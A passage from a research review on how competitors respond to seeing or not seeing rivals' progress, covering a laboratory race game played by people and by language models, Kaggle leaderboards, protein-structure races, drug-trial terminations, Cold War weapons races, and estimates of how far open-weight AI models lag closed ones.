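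The results therefore only weakly support the model by Stafford and colleagues in which a laggard gambles because it would otherwise certainly lose. Players in this experiment, by contrast, did not know when the race would end and could still hope that a leader would slow down.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. Two were from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google (Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Most are small, cheap models rather than their makers' strongest.

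The models differed far more from one another than the three groups of people did. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give the share of Unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk (the figures for people leave out the first round):

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
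| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to danger. It nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. An evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players copy strategies that earn more, predicts a similar pattern. With strong copying, the model predicts 99% Unsafe play at the lowest risk and 2% at the highest. Over the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and people 56%.

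Pham and colleagues call the models' policies "extreme" partly because each model played in much the same way from race to race. They sorted people into four types. The two largest were aggressive starters who tended to copy their rival (50%) and cautious starters (39%). By the same criteria, GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter in 99% of its games, while the three Gemini models almost never were. In a separate analysis of the first five rounds, they found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but every analysed game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two.

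This comparison exaggerates the difference because it is between 340 different people and 60 games played by each model. One person who played the race 60 times might be just as repetitive. The finding still matters for a race in which many competitors rely on the same model, since they could all take the same risks at once.

A model can also match people's average without playing as they do. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, close to the human figure. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The rival's last choice made up 48% of what the program relied on for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players mattered most, at 44%. These shares are weak evidence of how strong the influences were, because the program was barely better than guessing for people and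 GPT-5.4-nano, and no better for GPT-5-nano.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or fond of risk their company's executive was, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the least cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their Unsafe play.

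It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. A model that can't tell who is ahead can't respond sensibly to its position, even when it has been given that information.

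Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so these races can't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

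In these larger races, GPT-5-nano without instructions about risk chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led or shared the lead and 33% when it was last, a pattern consistent with the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han suggest for people. When told to favour risk, however, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders in those races were simply the copies that had already chosen Unsafe most often. The same process could explain why people who were ahead after an Unsafe choice tended to make another.

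### What hiding the rival's position might do

Neither study hid the rival's progress from players. People saw their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position after every round, and the models received the state of the race before each decision. Hiding this information could make players more careful, because they would no longer see the signals that prompt them to take risks. It could also make them less careful, because both might fear that they are behind.

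Experiments outside races give some support to the first possibility. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave students 100 points in each of 15 rounds, and the student in each group of four who finished the round with the most points won a cash prize. Students could bet any number of their points on a lottery with a 20% chance of paying four times the bet. The best strategy was to bet nothing, since a student who bet less than all three rivals would win whenever all three lost their bets, which happens 51% of the time. Students still bet 36.7 points on average when they did not learn the previous winner's total, and 50.5 when they did. The higher that total was, the more the others bet in the next round.

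Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, studied a trade-off between speed and care. Their 400 students predicted whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green, after turning over as many as they chose, from 5 to 15. Each student could turn over 100 cards in each of the experiment's four parts, so students who turned over fewer cards per prediction could make more predictions. Some students earned a fixed amount per point, while others earned more per point if they finished first in a group of five and less if they finished last.

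Among students who knew nothing about the others' results or methods, those who were competing made about one prediction fewer per 100 cards than those who were not. They thus took slightly more care, although this difference could be due to chance. Among students who had this information, those who were competing made about one prediction more than those who were not. Information about rivals therefore seems to have made competing students less careful. But checking only five cards gave the highest expected score, so being less careful was not necessarily a mistake, and it put nobody else at risk.

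In both experiments, students learned about completed rounds and everyone started each new round even, so neither tests how competitors behave when they can't see a lead that has built up over time. Evidence from professionals competing for large prizes comes closer. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero find that revealing the standings makes competitors just behind the leaders take greater risks.

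The second possibility arises because players who can't see a rival can't tell whether it is being careful or reckless. Suppose players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race can't see each other and must choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. The game's payoffs imply that when the maximum risk is 60%, a player should choose Safe only if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance the rival will too. When the maximum is 90%, a 3% chance is enough, and when it is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Fear of a hidden rival could therefore matter most when the risk is moderate and a player's best choice depends heavily on what it expects the rival to do.

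Being unsure of one's position can have a different effect from believing that one is behind. In the regression, a player who has just seen both sides choose Safe would choose Unsafe 57% of the time if it were a step behind and 43% if it were a step ahead. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the average is 50%, the same as in a race it knows to be level. But if two level players both think they are a step behind, as Moore and Cain's work on hard quizzes suggests they might, both will choose Unsafe 57% of the time.

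The averages would not cancel so neatly if competitors take the most risk when they are just behind the leader, as Genakos and Pagliero find. Secrecy could then make a close challenger take less risk, because it no longer knows the lead is within reach, and a distant one take more, because it wrongly thinks the lead is within reach.

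## Evidence from prize competitions, science and drug development

How much real competitors can see of their rivals depends on the field. Some online prize competitions post every team's score as it comes in. Biologists often don't know whether anyone else is working on the same protein, while drug companies usually hear when a rival abandons a drug. Researchers have used records from all three fields to study how competitors respond to one another. The stakes are much higher than in laboratory contests, but researchers have less control over what each competitor believes.

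### Public leaderboards in prediction contests

Kaggle is a website where organisations offer prizes for the most accurate predictions from a set of data, such as which of a bank's customers are dissatisfied. Teams can submit many attempts, and a public leaderboard immediately shows everyone's scores on part of the test data. The rest of the test data determines the final ranking. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) examines 57 of these contests, with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams. The public leaderboard was a good guide to the result, as the eventual winner finished in its top three in 79% of contests.

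Teams were more likely to quit when they could see they were far behind. About 6% of submissions were a team's last, and this share was 2.8 percentage points higher for teams whose scores were one standard deviation further behind the leader's. Among teams in the top quarter by score, however, distance from the leader made almost no difference.

Just after somebody raised the top score by a clear margin, teams that went on to finish in the top ten made about 5% more submissions, while the others made about 4% fewer. This fits the idea that a stronger rival motivates able competitors and discourages weaker ones. But teams reach the top ten partly by persisting, so the 5% increase may reflect determination rather than ability.

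All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so these patterns can't show what would happen without one. Lemus and Marshall therefore estimated the teams' abilities and costs in each contest, then calculated how the same teams would behave if they saw only their own scores. A weak team might keep trying because it wouldn't know it was far behind, while a strong team might stop too soon because it wouldn't know another team had beaten it. In their calculations, the second effect is larger on average, and hiding the leaderboard reduces submissions by about a fifth, mainly because abler teams submit less, and lowers the best score by 1.7%.

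The leaderboard is most useful when each attempt is expensive relative to the prize, and when able teams' scores vary a lot from one attempt to the next. The lead then changes hands more often, so a team that is behind has less reason to give up. But the calculations suggest that the leaderboard lowers the best score in about a fifth of the contests. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2025) also shows in theory that a leaderboard can reduce both the number of attempts and the expected quality of the winning one when a contest has a fixed end date.

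Lemus and Marshall assume that teams know their rivals' abilities, so these calculations concern hidden progress rather than hidden ability. They also assume that teams without a leaderboard correctly judge how likely each final score is. Nobody asked the teams what they believed, so the results leave out any effect of overconfidence.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that didn't depend on their model. They set up 44 small contests, each with five invited students and a $50 gift card for the winner, and added a leaderboard to a random half of the contests. Contests with a leaderboard averaged 39 submissions and the others 8, although similar numbers of students took part. The best scores were also higher with a leaderboard.

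But students without a leaderboard received no feedback, even on their own work. They couldn't tell whether a new attempt was better than the last, so they had little reason to keep trying. The experiment therefore shows that feedback greatly increases effort, but not how much of the increase comes from seeing rivals' scores. According to Lemus and Marshall, a 2017 study of design contests by Gross also concerns how competitors respond to their own past results rather than to a changing leaderboard.

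When progress is visible, an organiser can also reward it before the contest ends. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (2025), Lemus and Marshall propose prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds as well as on the final ranking. They study the idea with another estimated model and another randomised trial.

### Rushing to publish a protein

A careless scientific result can mislead everyone who uses it, whereas a careless entry in a prediction contest wastes only the team's own attempt. Structural biologists usually work out a protein's three-dimensional shape by growing crystals of it, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. More time can produce better crystals and a better model. The researchers then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that uses standard measures to assess how detailed the data are and how well the model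 fits them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to test whether competition makes scientists less careful. They studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, so the teams that solved them could have been racing for priority.

Rival teams in this field work largely in secret. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist doesn't know whether a rival has started the same project or how much progress the rival has made, but she knows how important the project is and therefore how likely it is to attract a rival. She must decide how long to keep improving her work before publishing, much like the players in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model. Hill and Stein predict that important projects attract more competition, so scientists finish them sooner and to a lower standard.

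To measure importance, Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite each protein structure, using only facts known before the project began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. University and company laboratories were racing another team on about 10% of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance, compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile.

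The more important proteins might also have been harder to solve, which could lower quality without any rushing. Large proteins tend to be harder, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size, but this reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. They also compared proteins solved by the same lead scientist, and the structures of the more important ones were still of lower quality. The gap therefore can't be due only to careless scientists choosing more important proteins.

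Their main test uses structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams set up to solve a wide variety of proteins. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to worry about being first. If important proteins were simply harder, quality should fall just as much in these groups as in ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein's estimates imply the following differences between the more and less important proteins:

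| Type of team | Difference in time from X-ray data to deposit | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 standard deviations lower |

Quality fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more in the laboratories that cared more about priority. For the least important proteins, the two kinds of team did work of similar quality. The comparison is imperfect because structural genomics groups tend to choose smaller and less-studied proteins. It isolates the effect of competition only if any hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both groups. The times also leave out the months spent growing crystals.

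A more direct comparison, between teams that were actually in races and teams that weren't, gives a weaker result. The racing teams finished about five months sooner, but their structures were of practically the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor measure of the competition scientists fear. A team that can't see whether it has a rival acts on how likely it thinks a rival is.

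Another test of whether racing makes teams rush compares human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because they have more medical uses. Teams finished work on human proteins about two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is evidence of rushing only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

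### What scientists believe about their rivals

Archive records don't show what researchers believed, so Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 active structural biologists about hypothetical projects. The biologists put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 72% when the project seemed likely to appear in a top journal, and at 57% when it seemed likely to appear in a less prestigious one.

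Only 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race, but Hill and Stein count a race only if the losing team had already deposited a nearly identical structure when the winner's became public. This excludes rivals that gave up before depositing a structure or were working on a related protein, so the low figure doesn't prove that biologists overestimate their competition.

In another question, some of the biologists were told that a rival was very likely (a chance above 90%) and others that one was unlikely (below 10%). The first group planned to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also scored 3.4% lower on a list of six kinds of check they might make before submitting, such as repeating key experiments. A similar survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields found shorter planned times in every field and fewer planned checks in most. But only about one in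 twelve of the researchers contacted gave complete answers, and people may not do what they say they would.

This survey is the study's best evidence that beliefs about rivals directly affect care, because Hill and Stein randomly chose which belief to suggest. However, both groups were fairly sure whether they had a rival. A scientist who thinks a rival is as likely as not might plan to take 14 months, halfway between the two groups. Telling such scientists whether they had a rival would then make some hurry and others slow down, with no change on average. If they instead hurried almost as much as scientists who were sure of a rival, secrecy would make research hastier. The survey had no group this uncertain, and the archive has no comparable laboratories that could see their rivals' progress. Hill and Stein therefore show that the fear of hidden rivals leads to corner-cutting, but not that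 openness would reduce it.

Scientists seem to rush even though those who lose a race still get much of the reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although the winners received more attention.

When other scientists later solve the same proteins again, they recover about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition. But this usually means starting almost from scratch, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. In the dangerous races modelled earlier, by contrast, a careless winner could cause a disaster that nobody can repair.

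### When a rival abandons a drug

A biologist may stop working on a protein without any public record, so her rivals may keep hurrying to beat someone who has already quit. Bobtcheff and colleagues contrast academic science with drug development, where companies must register their trials and disclose the results, so they can learn from a rival's exit.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how companies responded to the failure of rivals' drugs between 1997 and 2014. He focused on drugs in phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe in patients. As in the models of exit, a rival's failure reduces competition but can also suggest that the company's own project is less likely to succeed, in this case when the two drugs work in the same way.

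Suppose a company has to spend another 16 to complete a trial. Its drug has a 30% chance of success and would then earn 70, so continuing is worth 0.3 × 70 − 16 = 5 on average. The table shows how different kinds of failure might change this calculation, using invented numbers that follow the logic of Krieger's model. The last column gives the change he actually found in the rate at which companies abandoned their own drugs:

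| Rival drug that failed | Chance of success | Earnings if successful | Average gain from continuing | Change in the rate of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different technology | 30% | 100 | 14 | none on average |
| Different disease, same technology | 24% | 70 | 0.8 | 18% higher |
| Same disease, same technology | 15% | 100 | −1 | more than doubled |

Companies were most likely to quit after a failure that removed a direct competitor but also cast doubt on their own drug. Their doubts about the technology outweighed the benefit of less competition. If Krieger had combined all kinds of failure, he would have found almost no effect.

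In 2018, the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocked the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO inhibitor in melanoma, a skin cancer, and cited Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers also stopped three trials of an IDO inhibitor it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two other results fit the learning explanation. Companies with drugs in phase III trials, the final stage before approval, reacted less to every kind of news, presumably because they already had more results of their own. Companies also seemed more willing to test risky drugs when more rivals were using the same technology. Each rival's trial could reveal problems early, so the company could stop before paying the full cost of its own trial.

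Krieger didn't measure companies' beliefs directly. Two drugs that share a flaw may fail separately at about the same time, which would look as though one company had learned from the other. Krieger used the timing of failures to limit this problem and repeated the analysis on projects less likely to have failed on their own. He concluded that shared flaws do not explain the results. Companies also can't see every exit, because some projects neither advance nor officially end.

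His findings show when companies stop developing a drug, but not whether those that continue run worse trials. He roughly estimates that without this learning, companies would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials, at an extra cost of more than $2 billion. Some of the drugs they dropped might have worked, so the saving was not necessarily all a benefit.

When a company could learn nothing about its own technology from a rival's failure, it usually carried on as before, and it became less likely to quit if it had few rivals left. A competitor that stops out of caution may therefore have little influence on its rivals unless it also convinces them that their own projects are dangerous or likely to fail.

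## Historical weapons races run on wrong estimates of the rival

A government building a new weapon usually hides its failures as well as its successes, so its rivals have to judge its progress from spies' reports, photographs and boasts. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several such races to illustrate their model of luck and safety. They argue that a race becomes dangerous when two states can see that they are close, or when a state that can't see its rival's progress believes itself far behind. The historical evidence supports their claims about speed better than their claims about safety.

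### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small and never came close to producing one. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

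Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States put speed before safety partly because it was unsure of German progress. They quote Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, as saying he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail. (They attribute the quote to a letter to Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in 1945.) The remark suggests that overestimating Germany helped to start the Manhattan Project.

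The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies discovered that they had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan still gave them a reason to hurry, and they had already done most of the work.

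The best-known safety concern about that test came from Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, who had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The team's calculations showed that this was very unlikely, and they went ahead, although some of them still worried. Fear of Germany can't explain that decision, because Germany was already out of the race.

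Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, scientists could forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending soared. Emery-Xu and colleagues think safety fell at the same time, and they point out that scientists had stopped publishing their results. But publishing a discovery about fission doesn't make a bomb test safer, and secrecy kept the discovery from Germany. The halt in publishing shows that scientists took the race seriously, not that they took fewer precautions.

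### Sputnik

In the mid-1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other planned to launch a satellite. The United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The Americans discovered their mistake in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Eisenhower then told his officials to hurry. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

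Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a close race that became more dangerous once both sides could see how close it was. The race clearly sped up. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's study for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reports that Soviet successes in 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen long-range weapons programmes at once. The evidence about safety is thin. Haste could have caused the December failure, but early rockets often failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention the Challenger space shuttle disaster, but it happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

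After Sputnik, Americans who had underestimated Soviet satellites began to overestimate the Soviet missile force, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified long-range missile. The launch proved that the Soviet Union could build such a missile, but it didn't show how many it had.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union carried out its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. For the next four years, American agencies tried to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had or would soon have. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a memo in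 the same State Department collection.

| Date of estimate | Date it applied to | Main estimate of Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 |
| Mid-1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 125 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer than the Soviets. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty about Soviet missile numbers, but that definitive proof came only in late 1961.

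Soviet bluff caused part of the error. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. But Americans also misled themselves. According to the Arms Control Association, official US figures until January 1960 estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, rather than how many it probably would. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile programme, made the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy used them in his 1960 presidential campaign.

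Emery-Xu and colleagues present the missile gap as a case of private information. Khrushchev hoped that the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but it raced to catch up because it couldn't see his missiles. Their model assumes that each state knows the true odds of facing a strong or a weak rival, but the main American estimates were all too high, so the case involves bias as well as uncertainty. An underdog in a lottery contest does better to look weak, but Khrushchev cared more about political concessions than about winning a missile race.

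Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. The figure of 40 is plausible for land-based ICBMs. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, published before the error came to light, described plans for four squadrons of ten by mid-1961, plus 32 missiles on submarines. The figure of 4 is a later count. In September 1961, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, though it might be able to fire from only "a few". They also thought each launcher could fire again after some hours. American leaders therefore knew they were ahead but didn't know the ratio was ten to one.

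The American response fits the model less well, because a leader that discovers it is far ahead should relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the American force instead grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Programmes that began during the scare may have been hard to stop. The Americans had also been right to expect the Soviet force to grow, though they had badly overestimated its existing size. The September 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, which was about right, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for late 1963 put the number at 105 to 120.

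Here too, the historical record contains more evidence about speed than about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American response risky, but their evidence is the number of missiles, and they give no example of engineers dropping a precaution to build them faster.

Exposing the bluff was also risky. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, American officials debated whether to tell Khrushchev what they knew. Telling him might have made him more cautious over Berlin, but it might also have led him to speed up his missile programme. The news leaked in September 1961. A year later, the Soviet Union shipped medium-range missiles to Cuba, close enough to hit the United States. It already had hundreds of launchers for such missiles, so this was a quick way to narrow the real gap. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the decision is only partly an example of a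 laggard gambling once everyone knows it is behind.

### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa began working on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, finished its first in 1979 and had six by 1990. It then dismantled them, and admitted in 1993 that they had existed. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme but did not know how far it had got. The United States had stopped supplying nuclear fuel because South Africa refused international inspections, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite had found a test site in the Kalahari desert.

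Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy about South Africa's nuclear weapons prevented a race because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. This is hard to test because South Africa had no obvious rival to race against. The superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and none of South Africa's neighbours had a nuclear weapons programme to speed up in response. When South Africa's test site was discovered, the superpowers pressed it not to use the site, and no arms race followed. Secrecy probably protected South Africa from stronger pressure. The case therefore helps explain why a state might hide a weapon, but it is weak evidence that hiding one makes a race safer.

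### When hidden arms lead to war

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the technology itself, but misjudging a rival can also lead to war. They summarise a model by Kydd in which states that others consider weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms in negotiations. In another model, by Meirowitz and Sartori, states keep their strength secret for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely.

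Secret arming can cause a war that neither side wants. Suppose state A must offer state B a share of a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each side 0.1. B can secretly spend 0.1 on arms, which raises its chance of winning a war from 30% to 60%. Without the arms, B would accept a share of 0.2, but with them it would reject any offer below 0.5 and fight.

If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B could save money by only pretending to arm, as Khrushchev tried to do with his boasts. If A were sure that B hadn't armed, it would offer 0.2, and B would do better to arm and fight. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, B arms 60% of the time and A makes the higher offer two-thirds of the time. War breaks out when B has armed and A makes the lower offer, which happens 20% of the time. If A could see whether B had armed, B would always arm and there would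 be no war.

Bas and Coe model a strong state that receives unreliable signals about a weaker one's progress towards a new weapon. As Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it, the strong state's decision to attack depends more on how soon it expects the weapon to be ready than on whether the programme exists. It could therefore start an unnecessary war if it overestimates its rival's progress, or let the rival finish the weapon if it underestimates that progress. The Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear researchers when they were already at war with Germany, but the same fear of a German nuclear weapon could have started a war in peacetime.

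Overestimating a finished arsenal is dangerous too. During the missile gap, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for the period up to 1961 considered three possible Soviet programmes. Under the most threatening one, by about mid-1961 the Soviet Union could severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo. A government that believed this would have reason to launch its bombers at the first ambiguous warning.

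Evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Sample, which found that conflict was more likely in most arms races, but not in those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals.

### How far apart AI developers are

AI developers can test each other's released models, so they have better evidence than American analysts had in 1957. Estimates of the gaps between developers still vary widely. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

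Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind on 4 November, when its developer released it for download. The lag grew only because no better open model appeared in the 29 days between those dates. The lag shows how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level of ability, not how long catching up would take. By December, the best closed model scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for Kimi.

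For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI found a gap twice as long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests in October 2026. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between closed models released in March (157) and April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Raschka and Barry also measured different open models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet available for download. But on its own broad index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, which suggests that open models were further behind in cybersecurity than overall.

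The measured lag depends on the type of test, even within cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind in long simulated attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how well either kind of model would attack a well-protected target. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

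None of these figures includes unreleased models, and a released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and developers of open models may also have better unreleased systems. The figures also don't measure the gap between two closed laboratories, which may be each other's closest rivals.
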